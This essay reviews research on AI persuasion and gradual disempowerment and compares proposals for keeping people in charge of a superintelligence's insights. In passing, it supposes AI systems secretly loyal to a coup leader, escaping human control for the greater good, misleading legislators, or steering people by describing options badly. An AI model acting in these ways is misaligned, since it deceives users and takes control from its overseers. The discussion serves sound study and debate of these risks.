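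The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
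| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Relative to a comparison group, participants also donated 6.6p more of a £1 bonus when canvassers who had raised funds for Save the Children tried to persuade them, and 21.3p more when the AI did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found sizable effects on what people did.

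Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters typed about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters who had practised with it.

The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The conversation about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

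*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without their noticing. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

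Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), finding no evidence that the persuasive power of AI in studies has carried over to the real world.

This is less comforting when the advice is about how to live. Few people ask a chatbot to change their mind about economic policy, but many ask what they should do about a marriage or a job. If a superintelligence proposed a new way of life, people would presumably want to hear its reasons, and would themselves start the kind of open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points.

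### Consent after a persuasive conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, there is nothing wrong with consent that follows a good argument. Some evidence suggests that people respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people who believed in conspiracy theories. When it was told to offer only facts and counterarguments, without trying to persuade, their belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was trying to persuade them. It did much worse when it had to persuade without evidence.

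But false evidence may persuade people just as well. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their experiment's conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally persuasive. Participants could inspect the reasons they were given but mostly could not tell which were sound. They were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were wrong.

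Consent normally gives permission for a plan and is also evidence that the plan is good, because people tend to refuse bad plans. A very persuasive adviser weakens that evidence even if it never lies. Agreement beforehand, like approval afterwards, is evidence only if people would have been less likely to agree to something worse. If the adviser could talk them into almost anything, they would be no less likely to agree to a worse plan. They would then have to rely on the adviser's honesty and judgement as evidence that the plan is good.

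Permission also counts for less if people give it because of something false, or would withdraw it once the conversation's effect wore off. Someone who agrees to try a new working week can change their mind later, but someone who agreed to alter their brain permanently might find after ten months that most of their enthusiasm had gone and the change could not be undone. A brief lesson in AI literacy may give people some protection, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, but only against the AI systems that existed in 2026.

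An adviser that knew someone well would be even harder to resist. Queloz imagines a user saying they no longer value something, and the adviser replying, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". Lang thinks such evidence ought to be hard to resist, as it would be if it came from 30 close friends or the user's own diary. That is fair if the record is accurate and the adviser has not cherry-picked the occasions. But all 132 occasions are in the past, so they give someone having an unusual day a good reason to reconsider, but give a much weaker reason to someone who has really changed, and a new way of life is supposed to make such change possible.

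### From chatbots to a superintelligence

The disappointing effect on well-being in the British trial is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because participants had only one conversation with a model released in 2024, and much better advice might do much more good. The findings about how people respond to advice are more likely to last, because people will be much the same. They followed advice without becoming more cautious when the stakes were higher, preferred to hear that they were right, and rarely noticed false claims. Following advice this readily would often serve people well if the adviser were excellent, but none of these habits would help them notice if the adviser got worse.

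It is hard to say how persuasive a superintelligence would be. When the AI of 2026 argued at the debaters' pace, it was only as good as a well-prepared debater, so it may not have been choosing better arguments, and there is a limit to how fast people can read. A superintelligence might choose much better arguments, and it could talk to the same person every day for years, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how quickly the effect of a few conversations faded. Nobody has yet tested whether frequent open conversations would keep an opinion changed.

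### Losing control without a ruler

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that a society could also lose control without anyone persuading it to give control up, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.

Their argument starts from the dependence of economies, governments and cultures on people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This has always given ordinary people some power, even where they have few rights, because they can strike, refuse to pay or stop cooperating. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most of this work, a company that keeps its human managers will lose business to one that replaces them. A government that can live on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to care what its citizens think. As people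 become less necessary, they lose the means to correct these institutions when they stop serving human interests. These losses reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can still pay for political influence.

Each step towards relying on AI can be sensible. Suppose a town council lets an AI draft its budget because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The budget grows too long for residents to read, so they ask their own AIs to summarise it and write their objections, and the council uses its AI to answer them. Everyone saves time and follows the rules. But if the town then closes its library, there may be nobody who can explain why, or who knows how to run the town differently.

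Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", is for someone who claims the authority to rule, and nobody in this story does. People could end up with a way of life that neither they nor the machines chose. Kulveit and colleagues do not think that making each AI do what its owner wants would prevent this, because the owners would still be competing with one another. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the problem could start before AI replaces anyone, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

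The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps are open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are politically powerful in most democracies because they vote. People can therefore keep some influence after the economy stops needing their labour, at least while other people count the votes and staff the police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the forecast for assuming that AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost power. A society in that much upheaval might slow AI development, deliberately or not.

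*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shares people's aims. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Its writer guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than either a few people seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. The objection is strong if good results are all that matters. But someone who thinks self-determination is part of a good life would want people at least to decide on the handover, and in gradual disempowerment they never do.

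A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help if people as a whole could correct it. If each AI accepts correction only from its owner, a company could correct its AI at any time but might lose customers by doing so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. People with honest AI advisers could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. This might work well for mistakes that are easy to see and undo. For example, a town that misses its library can reopen it. Correcting course would be much harder for a country whose doctors, judges and engineers had never worked without AI. Even if everyone agreed that people should take those jobs back, training them could take a generation, and few people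 would be able to teach them.

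## Proposals for using machine insight while people keep the choice

Several writers have proposed ways for people to benefit from a superintelligence's discoveries without losing control of their lives. The proposals differ in how people make the choice, for example by voting, by deciding where to live, or through the machine's model of what they would want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense Fred's volition.

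Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligence should predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes largely agree. It would also consider how strong the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a firm wish held by 10% of people might block a vague preference held by 60%.

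Some of these wishes would be easy to explain to people today, others would seem obvious only after a long education, and some would be incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, especially when people could not understand the reason. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. The AI could therefore quickly warn people about a present practice, but might never introduce a strange new way of living. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to build in this caution from the start, because it could also make a bad first version harder to replace.

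One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". In his proposal, the programmers would have no more say than anyone else. The AI could replace itself or shut down if it found that people would not want such an AI. As people became wiser, their actual votes would gradually replace the AI's predictions of what they would want. In a June 2004 message, Yudkowsky added that humanity's volition would also decide how the AI works, so it is not something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy.

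Until people took over, though, they would be ruled according to a prediction of what they would choose. Suppose a government cancelled an election because a perfect opinion poll had already shown who would win. The party voters preferred would take office, but voters would lose the chance to change their minds during the campaign, and the habit of removing governments. Yudkowsky's proposal goes further than such a poll, because it predicts what people would want after changes they have not gone through. Critics of ideal-advisor theories doubt that an improved version of a person would still speak for the original.

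People would also find it hard to argue back. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by debating with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He said the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority, so nobody would be obliged to agree with them. But people who disagreed would not be able to change what the AI did.

Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter rule, which is that they should accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at guessing one another's real wishes and too fond of interfering. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, since a foolish order could be fatal if a powerful enough AI obeyed it.

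As a possible safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. But a good future might look appalling to the judge, as the present might to Benjamin Franklin. Even many American abolitionists in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage. Rejecting every shocking future would therefore rule out some great improvements, but a judge who had learned to ignore shock might approve a disaster.

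The proposal could also fail if people's predicted wishes conflict too much, in which case the AI is supposed to stop visibly and safely. The wishes might instead agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

### Deferring to the machine's opinion

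In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than theirs. This is one of his reasons for letting a superintelligence work out what is valuable instead of having programmers permanently build in their current opinions.

The principle is about what to believe, so people could defer to an AI and still make every decision. Someone could accept its forecast that a new diet would add five years to their life and still keep their current diet. But if people also deferred to the AI about which life would be better, they would have little left to decide except whether to act on their new beliefs. An unforeseen improvement would reach them as expert advice, possibly very quickly.

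People would have direct access only to a superintelligence's statements, not its beliefs, so even if it were right about nearly everything, deferring to it would go badly if it misled them. Rost points out that legislatures can delegate work to experts, such as central bankers, because they can monitor the experts and take the work back. With a superintelligence, the relationship might be reversed, because it would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

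### Better rules, with no one steering

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considers how a superintelligence could help people without making their own efforts pointless. Suppose an AI wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned almost all the money herself, but her work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given her the full $1,000,000 if it had predicted she would earn nothing.

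A second AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. She earns $999,750 as before and ends up with $1,999,750. This AI gives her 4,000 times as much money as the first but interferes less, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence might do best to improve the background rules of life and then leave individuals alone. The new rules would have to be as stable as gravity and simple enough for people to learn. People could then work with them as aeroplane designers work with gravity, by understanding them rather than pleading for exceptions. His 2004 essay includes a similar idea and gives ageing as an example of a present rule he would like to change. If a superintelligence ended ageing, people would still have to discover for themselves what a marriage or a career should be like when it could last 300 years.

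One reader objected that rules good enough to improve life might be too complicated to learn, and that living under them could feel like living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky admits that the second AI would be steering the woman after all if it had given her the million because it wanted her to finish with exactly $1,999,750. A superintelligence that chose rules for a whole society could foresee much of what people would do under them, so choosing the rules might amount to choosing the results. It would have to avoid aiming at particular lives, and people would find it very hard to check whether it did. They also could not opt out of rules that worked like laws of nature.

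### Decisions inside a superintelligent world

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that people can keep control of their decisions even if a superintelligence predicts those decisions or carries them out. The physical world already carries out everything people do, yet people still make their own decisions. They would lose control only if something changed them so much that the decisions were no longer theirs.

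To separate these cases, Nesov imagines every life story a person could have. He discards the stories in which, for example, a superintelligence rewrites the person's brain. The person's decisions in the remaining stories together show what they would legitimately decide. A superintelligence could not take over the deciding, because a decision it had steered would not count. Its discoveries would influence the result only if people in the stories made the same discoveries themselves or asked for help.

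A reader replied that people would defer to the AI and never develop the skills they needed to run their own lives. Nesov answered that he was claiming only that people do not automatically become unnecessary in a world that keeps them around. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring. On his account, people might exist only in the superintelligence's imagination and still count as influencing the world, which is not what most people who want to run their own lives want.

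Unlike physics, a superintelligence could also have plans for people and favour some stories over others. Nesov would mostly let the people in the stories decide which ones are legitimate. But somebody has to choose the first set of stories, and that choice could affect what the people in them decide.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner. He proposed a framework in which people would choose for themselves how to live, founding any kind of community with others who agreed to join. A community could be communist or very strict, but it could not force anyone to join or stay.

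Nozick compared designing something good with filtering for it. A designer works out the ideal and builds it. A filter removes the bad options from a large set, so it can find something nobody could have described beforehand. In his framework, people do the filtering by leaving communities they dislike. A superintelligence could invent thousands of new communities, and each would survive only if people chose to live there.

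The filter works badly when people cannot tell what is good for them, or when a community harms outsiders. It also works badly for children, who do not choose where they grow up. Nozick thought children should somehow learn about the alternatives, but a community might regard those lessons as an attack on its way of life. Leaving can also mean losing a home, a language and most of one's friends, so people may stay in a community they would never have joined.

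Somebody has to protect the right to leave, and Nozick gave this job to a minimal state. If a superintelligence did this instead, people could leave any community but not the framework itself. A family that wanted to leave a farming commune would depend on it to tell them which other communities had room, what they were like and how to get there. It could keep them on the farm without locking them in, by describing the alternatives badly.

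This problem would grow if legislators kept giving the superintelligence more tasks. Rost adds that society's separate checks on power may fail together, because courts, legislatures and voters all need to understand what the machine is doing. Several competing operators would help, since the family could ask another one, but much less if they all ran the same model. At a minimum, people would need to be able to enforce the right to leave without the machine's help.

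### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the best society would be before committing to anything permanent. MacAskill's more general idea is viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future. People could work toward viatopia before knowing what that future would look like.

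MacAskill wants society to aim for things that would be useful whatever people later decide to do, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also have society keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win. He prefers this to pursuing a particular utopia because past utopias look dreadful to later generations, and he expects that ours would too. He also thinks it would not be enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, the approach of piecemeal reformers such as Popper, because many huge problems would come at once when superintelligence arrives and people would have to decide which to tackle first.

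The notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On the scale used in *No Easy Eutopia*, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would score 0.6 and qualify. A safe and happy society that had permanently settled for a future worth 0.3 would not qualify, though many people would prefer to live in it. For people who do not think values can be measured like this, MacAskill suggests instead requiring a very high chance of a nearly ideal future and a very low chance of a terrible one.

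According to the notes, Nozick's framework could count as a proposal for viatopia, and the long reflection might not take many years because AI could do much of the thinking. Humans would make the decisions, and AI could forecast, check facts and advise. If AI found an improvement that humans had not foreseen, it would propose it, and people could debate, test or reject it.

One reader of the essay complained that no "we" can hold such a debate, since most people cannot or will not take part and the rest do not agree. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, accepts that most people are not trying to find the best possible future and are content once their main needs are met. He hopes to make viatopia attractive enough that they support it anyway. He envisions them governing themselves while AI advisers warn them against serious mistakes. But he also hopes society can be gently encouraged to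 converge on wiser values. Whoever does the encouraging would influence the result of a debate that is supposed to be open.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that AI advisers should push back against users where appropriate and gently guide them to more enlightened aims. He compares the user to a president, who is better off with advisers of good character than with yes-men. But a president has several advisers who disagree. If a few models guided hundreds of millions of people towards the same aims, those people's later agreement would be poor evidence that the aims were right.

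### Measures against lock-in

A long debate is useful only if people can still act on its conclusions. Forethought lists ways to prevent an early lock-in, but warns that many of them may be misguided. One is to have major new laws and institutions expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

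If AI greatly speeds up events, 20 years could be far too long. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing. He would also delay space settlement, because whoever first seized its resources might become permanently more powerful than everyone else.

He is especially worried that a small group could use AI to seize power. The AI might be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and could replace soldiers or officials who would have refused an order. He suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and having several companies supply military AI. He would also like to slow AI development at its fastest stage, perhaps by putting one country or an international project far enough ahead to pause. He recognises that this could create the concentration of power he wants to prevent, so he would divide power within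 the leading country or among the project's members.

### The price of keeping options open

The main objection to waiting is that people would die in the meantime, which is also the main objection to letting people refuse a wise ruler's plans. *Viatopia* raises the question of whether to cure diseases sooner or take time to become wiser, but does not answer it.

Arel suggests speeding up AI for medicine and education while slowing down its dangerous uses. This would avoid much of the harm from delay if the useful systems were separate from the dangerous ones. A narrow program that designs drugs could probably go ahead during a long reflection. But if the best medical researcher were a general superintelligence, society could not have its cures without having the superintelligence. The case for delay is much stronger for permanent changes to how people live than for a new cancer drug, because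 doctors can stop prescribing a drug.

Keeping options open is also a choice about how to live, and some valuable things depend on giving options up. A monk's vows would mean less if they had to be renewed every 20 years. People who believe that God has already revealed the right way to live may see no reason for society to keep looking. A society that forbade permanent commitments would favor people who value choice over people who value faithfulness.

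MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Some stability is necessary because a dictator could otherwise quickly end the debate, but it also means viatopia would lock in a little of its own design. The best defence is that people in an open society can still make binding commitments for themselves, whereas nobody can recover the options they lose in a lock-in.

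### What AI developers promise

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, tells Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and to put this above its other ethical principles if they conflict. Claude should do so even when it is confident that it knows better, because its training may have given it bad values or mistaken beliefs. This is nearly the opposite of epistemic deference, but the document presents it as a rule for the current period of AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that the constitution also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity.

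Microsoft's approach is to limit the AI itself. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, concentrate on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. Such a system might find a cure nobody had foreseen, but it would be less likely to propose a new way of living, such as a new kind of family. In a 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI stated that humanity should control how AI is used and ruled out using the models to undermine human autonomy.

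People disagree about which approach keeps humans in charge. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer what they see as OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders, because they worry that a model with long-term ethical goals might decide to escape human control for the greater good. An obedient model avoids this danger, but it leaves the choice with whoever gives the orders, who may not be the people who live with the results.

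None of these documents gives the public a way to enforce the promises. Anthropic writes that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the constitution for saying little about Anthropic's more specific guidelines and for avoiding the question of possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and the public's trust.

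### A school that takes twenty years to judge

Suppose a superintelligence designs a new kind of school that children attend from age five to fifteen. After five years they read worse than other children, and their parents are worried. But by 25 they are much happier and more capable than people who went to ordinary schools. The AI predicts all this at the start, but nobody can confirm it for twenty years.

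| Proposal | Who decides to open the schools | What happens after five bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI, from its prediction of what people would want | The schools continue unless the prediction changes |
| Epistemic deference | Officials who trust the AI's forecast | They continue, since the AI expected bad results |
| Background rules | Parents and teachers, if they think of the idea | Parents and teachers decide for themselves |
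| Nesov's life stories | Each person, as they would decide in the stories | Real parents' worries may not count |
| Nozick's framework | Families who choose to join | Many leave, and the schools may close |
| Viatopia | Voters, who approve a trial | The trial continues if voters remain patient |
| Developers' promises | Whoever is using the AI, such as a ministry | The ministry can stop, and the AI should not resist |

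Yudkowsky's system might close ordinary schools more easily than it could open the new ones, because preventing a harm would take less agreement than starting something new. He lists sending children to school among the practices that later generations might regard with horror. The AI would also have to predict the results of twenty years of childhood. If it simulated children in enough detail to do this, they might be conscious, and it would have run the trial on them without their consent. Yudkowsky wants to avoid creating such beings, even if that makes the predictions less accurate. Nesov's life stories raise the same problem.

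Officials who deferred to the AI would get the benefits soonest if it was right. If it was wrong, they might not find out for twenty years, because they would see poor reading scores either way. Under Yudkowsky's background rules, the AI would not run schools, so children would benefit only if people came up with the design themselves.

In Nozick's framework, parents could remove their children after five years, before the benefits appeared. The filter would then reject a good school because families left, as it normally does with bad ones. Parents who stayed might be unusually patient or devoted to the idea, so their children's success would not show how the school would suit others.

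A viatopian trial could get better evidence by choosing pupils at random from the applicants and comparing them with those who missed out. But waiting has a drawback here too. About 130 million children are born each year, so some 2.6 billion would be born during the 20-year trial, and most of those who went to school would attend ordinary ones. A law that expired after 20 years would come up for renewal just as the first class turned 25, with results from only that year group, and Jefferson's 19-year limit would end the trial a year before that.

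People could start to judge the AI's school design without either trusting it for twenty years or giving up after five. Before the first school opened, the AI could publish predictions that would help distinguish its design from a failure, such as how well pupils would solve unfamiliar problems at eight and how many would have close friends at twelve. Independent researchers could check the predictions, and parents could move their children if the predictions failed. Early results could not prove that the pupils would flourish as adults, but they would give parents better evidence than the AI's word while they waited.
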